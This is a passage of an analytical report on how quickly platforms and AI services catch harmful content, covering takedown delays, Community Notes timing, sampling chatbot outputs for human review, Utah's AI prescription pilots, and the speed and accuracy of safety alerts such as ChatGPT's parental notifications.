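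In both models, removing posts after a day helps somewhat, but the reduction is about 60% in Truong and colleagues' model and 13–29% in Schneider and Rizoiu's. Most of this difference comes from the posts' half-life. Posts in Truong and colleagues' simulation circulate for several days, so one day is a small part of that time. Under the two hashtags Schneider and Rizoiu studied, half of the direct reactions arrived within 15 minutes, so removal after a day could prevent only the late ones. The definition of delay also matters, because a *mean* delay of one day includes many removals within the first few hours, while Schneider and Rizoiu remove every post at exactly 24 hours.

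The estimate may still be optimistic, because it assumes that moderators also find and remove every harmful post further down the chain within 24 hours of it appearing, which few platforms could promise.

YouTube has a longer delay in the European database than Facebook or Instagram, but a shorter one relative to how long people keep viewing content on each platform. YouTube's 286 days are about 32 of its half-lives, while Instagram's 87 days are about 104 and Facebook's 31 days about 425. According to the survival curve, YouTube removes about 3% of illegal videos within one half-life, and Facebook removes about 0.2% of illegal posts.

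### What Facebook's removals prevented

The number of posts a platform removes doesn't show how many people it protected. Edelson and colleagues propose measuring *prevented dissemination* instead. They trained a model to predict how much engagement a post would eventually get, then compared that prediction with the engagement the post had when Facebook removed it. If the model predicts 1,000 likes, shares and comments and the post had 730 at removal, the platform prevented 27% of the predicted engagement.

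Among the tracked posts, removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement. About 0.7% of English posts, 0.5% of Russian posts and 0.2% of Ukrainian posts were removed, and Edelson told the university that most of these were some form of spam.

That is a better result than a mean delay of 31 days would suggest. If removed posts gathered attention at about the same pace as others, Facebook must typically have removed them between 3 and 48 hours after posting. Spam is probably easier to recognise than illegal speech, and software can catch much of it. The study ran for only six weeks, from mid-June to the start of August 2023, so it could not record removals that came months later. The 24–30% therefore describes Facebook's quicker removals of mostly obvious violations. The figure is also based on a prediction, and it counts engagement, though many people read a harmful post without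 reacting to it.

Edelson blames the mismatch between fast recommendations and slow moderation. A platform could close the gap by speeding up moderation or slowing down recommendations. Showing a new post to fewer people in its first hours would lengthen its half-life and give moderators more time, but it would also slow the spread of harmless posts.

### Notes that arrive after the crowd has left

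Community Notes on X leaves a misleading post online and adds a correction underneath. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Because X releases the data, researchers can measure how much delay reduces a note's effect on real posts.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X published a note on 6,757 of them. The team compared each of these with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a published note that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. The difference between the post and its control after that point is the estimated effect of the note.

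In the 48 hours after a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1% compared with the control, but over the post's whole life they fell by 11.6%. Views fell by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall. The team also divided the posts into four equal groups by how late the note came. The last column below is the overall fall divided by the fall after the note.

| Note appeared after | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
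|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

For almost two days, a note remains nearly as persuasive to the people who see it, but its overall benefit shrinks, mainly because fewer people are left to see it. A note added after 47 hours may even backfire slightly, since views rose by 13.6% and replies by 27.0% compared with the control, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. Slaughter and colleagues warn that the four groups differ in more than timing, so the table does not prove what a faster note would have achieved on the same post.

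Notes usually arrive too late to fall in the first row. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a post's first helpful note came after a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) cites an average of 26 hours and adds that X publishes only 9% of notes.

Part of the delay comes before anyone writes a note, and part comes while the note waits for ratings. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before a note was written and 7.2 hours waiting for ratings. *Better with Experience* (2026), also on health posts, puts both delays between six and just over seven hours. People may now be writing notes sooner, but the two samples differ, and the wait for ratings has hardly changed.

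Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, which human volunteers then rate like any others. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these programs, which their own team at X built. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X published. When it and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up on the same post, it was first 60% of the time.

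The program still has to wait for people before and after it writes a note. It finds posts through feeds that depend largely on users asking for a note or questioning a claim, and the median post was 185 minutes old when it entered the broadest feed. In the most selective feed, where there are the most requests, the median age was 604 minutes. Once the note is written, about ten volunteers must rate it before X can publish it. Miller and colleagues don't report the total delay, so it isn't clear how much sooner readers now see a correction.

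Laprevotte found that, of some 530,000 unpublished notes that had failed only on their helpfulness score, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. He designed a rule that publishes a note if its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has published before. In a replay of ten months of data, the rule published about 36,000 extra notes but sped up the notes X published anyway by a median of only 0.9 hours, which is a small gain if the typical delay is still around 15 hours.

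### Deadlines start when somebody complains

Takedown laws give a platform a set number of hours to act after a complaint or an order, but they don't limit the delay before then.

| Place | Content | Deadline | Starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Illegal content in general | None in hours; "expeditiously" | Notice or knowledge of the content |
| EU | Terrorist content | 1 hour | An order from a national authority |
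| US | Intimate images published without consent | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown |
| India | Unlawful content | 3 hours | A court order or government notice |
| India | High-risk content such as nudity | 2 hours | A complaint |

The first row covers the DSA. Schneider and Rizoiu describe its limit as 24 hours, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Act replaced such deadlines with general duties to act in time. Earlier laws in Germany and Austria had given platforms 24 hours for obvious cases and a week for the rest. The one-hour rule comes from a separate EU regulation of 2021. The United States has no general deadline; its 48-hour rule is in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also covers AI-generated images. Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that India cut its limit for official orders from 36 hours to three in February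 2026. The law firm Freshfields lists the two-hour limit among the same changes.

Platforms already act fairly quickly after a complaint. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between notice and action, and platforms in Germany and Austria said they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of notice. Much of the delay in the European database must therefore come before anyone reports the post.

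A stricter deadline can't do much to shorten the time before a platform learns of a post. Suppose Facebook's mean of 31 days consists of 30 days in which nobody reports the post and one day of review. A law that cut the review to three hours would shorten the total by 21 hours, or about 3%. To shorten it substantially, the platform would have to find the post sooner, with better software or more people. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add the time of detection or notice to each database entry, so that this split could be measured rather than guessed.

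A deadline is more useful when the victim finds the content early. Someone whose former partner has published intimate photos may report them within minutes, in which case the platform causes nearly all of the delay.

### What haste costs

Moderators working to short deadlines will make more mistakes. To decide whether a post is illegal, they may need to know the country's law, the language and the context. A platform that faces fines for missed deadlines also has a reason to remove anything doubtful. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour rule in 2020 partly for this reason. It held that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge's ruling, and so threatened freedom of expression.

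Schneider and Rizoiu think the large platforms have enough staff to meet such deadlines, and cite a 2020 estimate that each moderator handled 600 to 800 reports a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 36 to 48 seconds per report. A moderator may be able to recognise spam in that time, but can hardly judge whether an insult is illegal in Austria.

There is little direct evidence of how many extra mistakes a deadline causes. Truong and colleagues cite a survey of comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023, which found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared had been legal. Not all of these were necessarily moderators' mistakes, because some commenters delete their own comments and platforms may remove legal ones that break their rules. The survey also didn't compare these figures with figures from a period without deadlines.

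Platforms could avoid part of the conflict by treating clear and doubtful cases differently. Truong and colleagues recommend immediately removing only obviously illegal posts. Platforms can show the rest to fewer people while moderators review them. If a post turns out to be lawful, its author has lost some readers for a day or two. This is less harmful than deletion, though it may matter a great deal for news.

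The Indian rules that introduced the three-hour limit also require large platforms to find and block exact copies of anything they have removed on official orders. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The three-hour limit probably explains little of this rise. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) attributes the rise to the automatic search for copies, and Meta also says that formal orders did not drive it.

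Copy-matching removes the long wait for a complaint because the software needs only one decision to act on every copy. But if that decision is wrong, or the software matches too loosely, it repeats the mistake just as quickly. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the rule, saying that Meta has blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations that have only the name or picture of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. Meta says its system looks for identical copies and that it is still refining the system. The court has not yet ruled on the claim. Sinha reports that some of the blocked posts later came back, in some cases presumably after most of their readers had moved on.

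## Which outputs should reviewers be given?

Suppose a health chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, 20 of them harmful, and its reviewers have time to read 200. The service might choose those 200 to find as many harmful answers as possible, because each one found may let reviewers help somebody. Or it might choose them to estimate how many answers are harmful and tell whether the chatbot is getting better or worse. A selection that works well for one purpose usually works badly for the other.

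If the service chooses at random, every answer has a 2% chance of selection, and reviewers receive on average

200 × 20/10,000 = 0.4

harmful answers a day, or two every five days. Their findings give a fair picture of the chatbot, but 98% of the people who got a harmful answer get no help.

Now suppose that software gives every answer a risk score and reviewers read the 200 with the highest scores. If those include 60% of the harmful answers, reviewers see 12 a day, thirty times as many. This is clearly better for rescue. But the reviewers never see the other eight, and they can't tell from their work how many they are missing. If an update to the chatbot adds 50 harmful answers a day that the software scores as safe, the reviewers still find 12, and the people running the service may conclude that nothing has changed.

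A service can also split the work. Reviewers read the 150 answers with the highest scores and 50 that the service draws at random from the remaining 9,850. If the top 150 contain 11 harmful answers, nine are left, and the random part meets one of them on

50 × 9/9,850 ≈ 0.046

of days, or about every 22 days. So the service gives up one harmful answer a day in exchange for one every three weeks. As a way of helping people, that is a terrible bargain.

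The random part is still needed because only it can reveal harmful answers that the ranking misses. After the bad update, it would contain a harmful answer about every three days instead of every 22, which would give the service reason to investigate. It also supplies harmful answers that the software wrongly scored as safe, which are the examples developers most need for improving the software.

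### Counting when the chances are unequal

The service can't estimate the number of harmful answers by adding up those reviewers find, because it gave some answers a far better chance of selection than others. Statisticians correct for this by weighting each harmful answer found by the inverse of its selection probability. Reviewers were certain to read the top 150 answers, so each harmful one among them counts once. The others had a chance of 50/9,850, or one in 197, so each harmful one among the 50 chosen at random counts as 197, representing itself and 196 unread answers.

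On most days, the estimate is therefore 11. On a day when the random part contains one harmful answer, it jumps to 11 + 197 = 208. Both figures are far from the true 20, but over many days they average

11 + 0.0457 × 197 ≈ 20.

The average takes a long time to become reliable. In 90 days, the random part covers 4,500 answers and would typically contain about four harmful ones. From four, the service would estimate that the ranking misses nine harmful answers a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 22. By the usual statistical standards, the service would need roughly 500 days of data before an update and 500 after it to tell whether the update had doubled the number missed. Fifty random reviews a day can reveal a sudden large failure, but not ordinary fluctuations.

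A *stratified* sample makes better use of the same 50 reviews. The service divides the answers into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose six of the nine missed answers are among the 1,000 with the next-highest risk scores, and three are among the other 8,850. If reviewers read 40 answers from the first group and 10 from the second each day, they will see a harmful answer about every four days.

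The weights are now 25 for the high-risk group and 885 for the low-risk group. A single harmful answer found in the low-risk group would add 885 to that day's estimate, and reviewers would find such an answer less than once in nine months. A service that doesn't yet trust its risk score should therefore review more than ten answers from the low-risk group. It can also stratify by drug, language or age, which guarantees some reviews for small groups of users who would seldom appear in a random sample of 50.

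### What complaints leave out

Users can also select cases for review by complaining. Complaints are easy to collect, and they may contain facts that the chat log doesn't, such as a rash that appeared two days after the first tablet. But users have to suspect that something is wrong before they complain. A woman whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about her paracetamol overdose has no reason to complain until she feels ill.

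Pinterest, where people share images and videos, has compared user reports with random sampling. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that the company has run daily for more than a year. They found only a weak correlation between how much violating content users saw and how many confirmed reports users made. Some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare kinds of harm produce too few reports to analyse.

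Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody knows the probability that a harmed user will complain. Complaints may rise because of more harm, more users or a more prominent complaint button. They are still worth following up to help the people who make them, and both Utah pilots combine them with other reviews. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the last phase at Legion Health adds audits after incidents to its regular sampling. The Doctronic agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, requires a quarterly analysis of the cases that went to a physician. From the second phase, the company must also track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician.

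### How platforms estimate what people see

Large platforms use random samples to estimate *prevalence*, which usually means the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. They sample views instead of posts, so at Facebook a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view (Facebook, 2019).

Sampling posts equally can give a very different result from sampling them in proportion to their views. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, ten break the rules. The 990 harmless posts have 100 views each, nine of the bad ones have 10 views each, and the tenth has 10,000. Bad posts then make up 1% of posts but 9.2% of views. If moderators had removed the tenth post before anyone saw it, the share of posts would hardly have changed, but the share of views would have been only 0.09%. A platform that wants to know whether it protects people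 needs to measure the share of views.

Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful content: they see it before anyone detects or reports it, they see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody ever detects or reports it. Prevalence includes all four, so a platform can't lower it just by counting differently, but the figure alone doesn't show whether faster review or better detection would help more.

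Counts of removed posts are much easier to misread. In 2021, Facebook's "proactive rate" for hate speech was over 97%, meaning that of the hate speech it removed, the company found nearly all before a user reported it. If Facebook finds 97 hate speech posts, users report three and another 900 go unnoticed, the proactive rate is still 97%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate doesn't show what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important metric.

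YouTube has a similar measure, the Violative View Rate. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share that break its rules, leaving out spam. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method, and in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) he called it "thoroughly sensible", though he worked from company documents, interviews with its data scientists and summary data. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found prevalence figures like this one only from Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

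Pinterest combines a random sample with a risk score. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

Posts with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and the constant gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues then weight each post by the inverse of its selection probability. Across three policy areas, choosing posts by both risk score and views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as choosing by views alone, with the same number of labels.

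This method is also safer than reading only the top of a ranking. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much worse at recognising violations. The prevalence estimate stayed correct on average, although its confidence interval became 63% wider. Reviewers reading only the top 200 would have counted fewer violations, with no sign that the score had become worse.

But relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In the same simulated population, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and squaring it narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the sample then consisted almost entirely of high-scoring posts and the occasional low-scoring violation had a very large weight.

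Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so a health service would gain little from weighting by views. It could instead weight by possible damage, for example by making renewals of blood thinners ten times as likely to be selected as renewals of allergy tablets. It could still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### Letting a language model read first

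Human reviewers could not label enough posts for daily estimates, so Pinterest has a large language model label the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut the cost more than tenfold and the time about fifteenfold. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy, the company can usually detect a 5–6.5% change in prevalence from one week to the next. The health service with 50 random reviews a day could not confirm a doubling in a year.

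The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of human reviewers, but small errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the model recognises and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. The measured prevalence is then

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose θ is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The measured figure is then 0.19%, almost twice the true one, because about half of the posts the model flags are harmless. If the company knows r and f, it can subtract f from the measured figure and divide the result by r − f, which gives 0.1%. To estimate r and f, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. The same arithmetic applies to human labelers. Meta sometimes has two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement.

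Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the next reports will reflect the change. Readers will need to know whether a rise or fall in prevalence comes from the content or from the new labels. When Pinterest replaces the risk score it uses for sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree. Meta could do the same with its human and AI labels.

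In Utah, the Doctronic agreement requires a language model to judge every patient interaction for quality assurance and safety. It doesn't specify whether the model's verdicts will help decide which 5–10% of renewals physicians read each month in phase three. If they do, physicians will probably see more unsafe renewals than they would in a random sample, which is good for those patients. But the rate at which physicians agree with the AI will then fall even if the AI is as good as before, unless the company weights the results or reports the random cases separately.

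The hypothetical service with 10,000 answers could likewise have a model read them all, then have people read the ones it flags and a random sample of the ones it passes. The random sample is essential because the judging model may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If it also classifies ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin, it will approve the 11 p.m. answer from the first section.

Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement, so when the model finds a violation in the sample, the label doesn't trigger any action against the post or its author. A health service could not defend the same rule. A reviewer who finds a dangerous answer in the random sample should record it for the estimate and then phone the patient.

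### Why radiologists are giving up scores

Radiologists have tried small samples for another purpose, to judge the people who read the scans. In 2002, the American College of Radiology introduced RADPEER, a program in which radiologists score one another's past work. According to the college's *Understanding RADPEER*, a radiologist reading a new scan often looks at earlier images of the same part of the body. She can then score her colleague's reading of those images with little extra work.

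The scored cases can't be a random sample of all readings, although Orenstein's *Peerless Review*, a 2019 trade magazine article, describes the choice of cases as random. No one scores a reading until the patient comes back for another scan. If the patient recovers without one, moves to another hospital or dies, the earlier reading never enters the program.

Even a random sample would be too small to judge one person. Suppose colleagues score 200 of a radiologist's readings in a year, and 0.4% of all their readings contain a serious error, the same as the share of emergency scans that led to a recall in Seoul. The sample would contain 0.8 serious errors on average. By chance alone, 45% of equally skilled radiologists would have none, and 19% would have two or more and might look careless.

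In nearly two decades, nobody showed that scoring made radiologists better or measured their performance reliably, and many practices have moved to *peer learning*, which Sharpe recommends in *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement*. Radiologists choose instructive cases from their own work and discuss them without scores or blame. This is a sensible way to prevent future errors, because one well-chosen case can teach a whole department, but it doesn't produce an error rate. If a department discusses ten cases in March and five in April, its radiologists may have made fewer mistakes or just had less time to look for them.

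The American College of Radiology's undated page *RADPEER* announces a replacement called RADPEER QI, which keeps the routine reviews and adds case discussions, so the College now seems to want both.

Two hundred reviews spread over twenty radiologists give a department only ten for each, but an AI service can pool all 200 if a single system produced the outputs. If the company then changes the system, reviews of the old version may not describe the new one.

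### What can 1,000 reviews in Utah prove?

Legion can move on to monthly sampling only if physicians disagree with its AI on at most nine of the 1,000 requests they review afterwards. Nine in 1,000 is 0.9%, but the true rate of disagreement could be higher, since those requests might have produced unusually few disagreements by chance. The 95% upper bound is about 1.6%. If the true rate were above that, nine or fewer disagreements would turn up less than 5% of the time. In 20,000 later renewals, physicians might therefore have objected to 180, or to as many as 320.

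The test is also hard for the company to pass. If physicians' true rate of agreement with an AI were exactly 99%, the AI would pass less than half the time. That rate would have to be about 99.5% for the AI to have a 95% chance of passing.

All nine disagreements could concern a missing detail, or all nine could be dangerous renewals, and the threshold treats both results alike. The fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce gives no separate limit for serious errors. Suppose the state added one and allowed none at all in the 1,000 cases. If serious errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

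p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n cases without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Finding no serious errors would therefore be compatible with up to 60 in 20,000 renewals. If physicians recognise only 60% of the serious errors they read, the bound rises to 0.5%, or 100 patients. To show that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals, the state would need to review 30,000 renewals and find none, even if physicians never missed an error.

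The 1,000 reviews are even less likely to reveal a rare fault. If an error occurs once in 5,000 renewals, the chance that the sample contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%.

With a detection rate of 60%, a physician would have about an 11% chance of noticing the fault before the AI enters the final phase.

Testers can look for such faults deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says an outside "red team", a group that tries to make a system fail, found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's AI under hostile use. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. A deliberate test can show that a fault exists, but not how many patients would encounter it, so Utah needs evidence from both testing and actual use.

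The AI's decisions could be wrong even if the physician agreed with all of them, because both may be missing the same blood test result. Disagreement doesn't prove the AI wrong either. If two physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time, as the State of Utah's early data on Doctronic suggest, even an AI that never made a mistake would agree with physicians far less than 99% of the time.

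Legion's AI may still pass fairly, since it handles a narrower set of medicines and must refer more of the difficult patients to a clinician. But it might also pass because its reviewers tend to accept whatever it recommends. The state could check this by asking physicians to decide a random set of renewals without seeing the AI's recommendations. A separate panel could then rate how serious each disagreement was, and someone could contact the patients three months later to find out what happened.

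These weaknesses matter more if a good result leads a service to end human review. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three pilots approved in October could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. A service that ends human review also stops drawing a random sample, so it would have to learn of new faults from complaints, hospital admissions or another AI.

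### How many people does a fault reach first?

Each time a recurring fault affects somebody, the chance that a reviewer reads the output and recognises the fault is coverage × detection rate. The average number of people it reaches up to and including the first catch is therefore

1/(coverage × detection rate).

With 5% coverage and a detection rate of 60%, a fault reaches an average of 1/0.03, or about 33 people, before reviewers catch it. This average doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs, but the time to catch it does. Reviewers take about three days on average to catch a fault that affects ten people a day, and nearly three years if it affects one person a month. The number of people affected also varies widely by chance. Reviewers catch half of such faults by the 23rd person, while one fault in ten reaches more than 75.

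The real numbers will be higher, because more people get faulty outputs before a reviewer reads the sample. If physicians read their sample only at the end of each month, a fault that affects ten people a day may affect 300 people before anyone reads the first case.

In this formula, coverage means coverage of the particular fault, which depends heavily on how the service chooses cases for review. The table uses the earlier example of the service with 200 reviews a day. Its last column assumes a detection rate of 60% and a fault that the risk score never picks up.

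| Choice of 200 outputs | Harmful outputs in the sample each day | People an overlooked fault reaches, on average, by the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.4 | 83 |
| All top-ranked | 12 | No limit |
| 150 top-ranked, 50 random | About 11 | 328 |

The split service finds almost as many harmful answers as the fully ranked one, but if the risk score fails to detect a dangerous fault, the fault may reach hundreds of people before a reviewer catches it. If that is too many, the service can assign more of its reviews to randomly chosen answers or hire more reviewers. It can also retrain the risk score on the first case reviewers catch. If similar answers then always rank near the top, the same fault would reach fewer than two people on average before a reviewer caught it again.

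## When should a case go to a human at once, and what makes an alert work?

A case needs an alert when harm will probably come before ordinary review and the person alerted can still do something about it. A user who describes a plan to kill himself tonight meets both conditions. Someone who takes an overdose in the evening also can't wait for reviewers to reach the conversation the next morning, even if it is near the top of their list. An unsuitable 90-day prescription usually doesn't need an alert, because a reviewer who reads it tomorrow will still be in time.

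### What a threshold costs

Alerting software typically scores each conversation, and the service sets the threshold above which a human gets an alert. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous conversations that trigger an alert. *Specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that don't.

Take 10,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and software with a sensitivity of 90%. It raises an alert for nine of the ten. If its specificity is 95%, it also raises alerts for 5% of the 9,990 harmless conversations, or about 500. The positive predictive value is then

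9/(9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%.

At a specificity of 99.5%, false alarms fall to about 50 a day, and 15% of the 59 daily alerts are real.

If staff can read 60 alerts a day, the first setting leaves about 449 unread every evening. After a week, more than 3,100 are waiting, and a new alert will wait about 52 days if staff read them in order. If staff instead pick 60 of the 509 alerts at random each day, they will see only about one of the nine dangerous conversations.

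The better specificity usually comes with lower sensitivity. If a service raises the threshold on the same software, sensitivity might fall to 60%. Staff would then get about 56 alerts a day, six of them real, and could read them all. The software would miss four dangerous conversations a day, up from one, but staff would promptly see six instead of one.

Even 59 alerts a day are too many for a team that can read 60, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Assume that reviewers work around the clock and take one case at a time, that alerts arrive at random, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. The average time from alert to decision, in days, is then

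1/(alerts the team can read per day − alerts that arrive per day).

If a team can read 60 alerts a day and receives an average of 58.95, the average delay is 0.95 days, or about 23 hours. To cut that to one hour, the team would need the capacity to read about 83 alerts a day, which would leave it idle nearly 30% of the time. If a manager then cuts the team to save money because reviewers are idle, the delay will return.

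How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Let B be the benefit of alerting someone to a real emergency and C the cost of a false alarm. If the chance that a case is real is p, an alert does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C/(B + C).

If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. That might be right for asking a reviewer to spend two minutes on a conversation. A mistaken police visit to a teenager's home does far more harm than an unnecessary review, so the threshold for a visit needs to be much higher.

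A service can therefore use a low threshold for human review and a higher one for contacting anyone outside the service. If reviewers forward 90% of the nine real cases and dismiss 90% of the 50 false alarms, about 13 notifications go out, and 62% of them are real. The reviewers would also wrongly dismiss about one of the nine real cases.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Part of the reason is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see many false alarms pay less attention to later alerts, including real ones.

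Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert, for example when they know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of alerts and that about 53% of those overrides were appropriate. That leaves roughly a quarter of all alerts where the doctor should have changed something and didn't. The override rate alone therefore doesn't measure the quality of the alerts or how careful the doctors are.

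The best-known example of a disappointing alert comes from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was built by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 18% of all stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics from their doctors in time, so most of the correct alerts added little.

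A later analysis from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), explains part of this. When the team excluded scores produced after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Some of its apparent skill came from tests that doctors order when they are already worried. A chatbot alert could have the same problem if it fires only after the user has said that an ambulance is on its way.

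Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found a benefit in a randomised trial of the Epic model at an emergency department in Cleveland. The alert appeared in the patient's record and also went to an emergency pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under usual care, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial included only about 600 patients at one hospital, but it suggests that even a mediocre alert can speed up treatment if it goes to someone whose job includes the next step. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Both the Michigan tests and the Cleveland trial used the earlier version.

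### What happens when schools monitor pupils' messages

Gaggle is an American company whose software scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts to find signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. Gaggle's reviewers check what the software finds before the company alerts the school.

*Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (Associated Press, 2025) draws on public records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The surveillance software Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be no problem, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

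The officials therefore considered about one alert in three to be real. This is a good result compared with the sepsis model's 12%, and a school may think it worth reading 1,200 alerts to find 400 pupils with a real problem. The false alarms were serious because of how adults responded to them. The Associated Press also describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates. The school's monitoring software flagged the joke, and police arrested her before the morning was over and kept her in a cell overnight.

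The Lawrence figures also leave out pupils in danger whose messages Gaggle never reported. To estimate how many there were, the district would have to check a random sample of the messages the software had not flagged, and so read even more of pupils' private writing.

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, along with other parental controls. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. If software detects a possible danger, a small team of trained reviewers reads the case and decides whether to contact the parent by email, text message or push notification. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false because it considers alerting a parent better than staying silent.

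The first version of ChatGPT's parental alerts was slow by design. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after the conversation. They took longer when testers at Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the alerts took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and some never came.

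Such a delay defeats most of the purpose of an alert. Suicide prevention experts wrote to OpenAI in 2025 that the most acute crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, as *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* reports. A parent who hears after two days may learn of a crisis that has already passed or ended in harm. A late alert can still be useful, because the teenager may have another crisis.

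When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, and that full-time employees review everything the software flags before OpenAI notifies a parent. She told CNN that the company has enough staff. Josh Golin of the child advocacy group Fairplay doubted this and asked how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each chat, which are the inputs to the queue formula.

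The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested the alerts before and after the August launch. The table combines its results, from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), with the earlier ones.

| Test | Alerts received | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Some; others never came | 24 to over 48 hours |
| July–August 2026, one account used for weeks | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| August–September 2026, another account used for weeks | 2 | Within the hour |
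| August–September 2026, more than a dozen new accounts | 0 | None came |

In the last test, the testers played four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. They explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the start, and the conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

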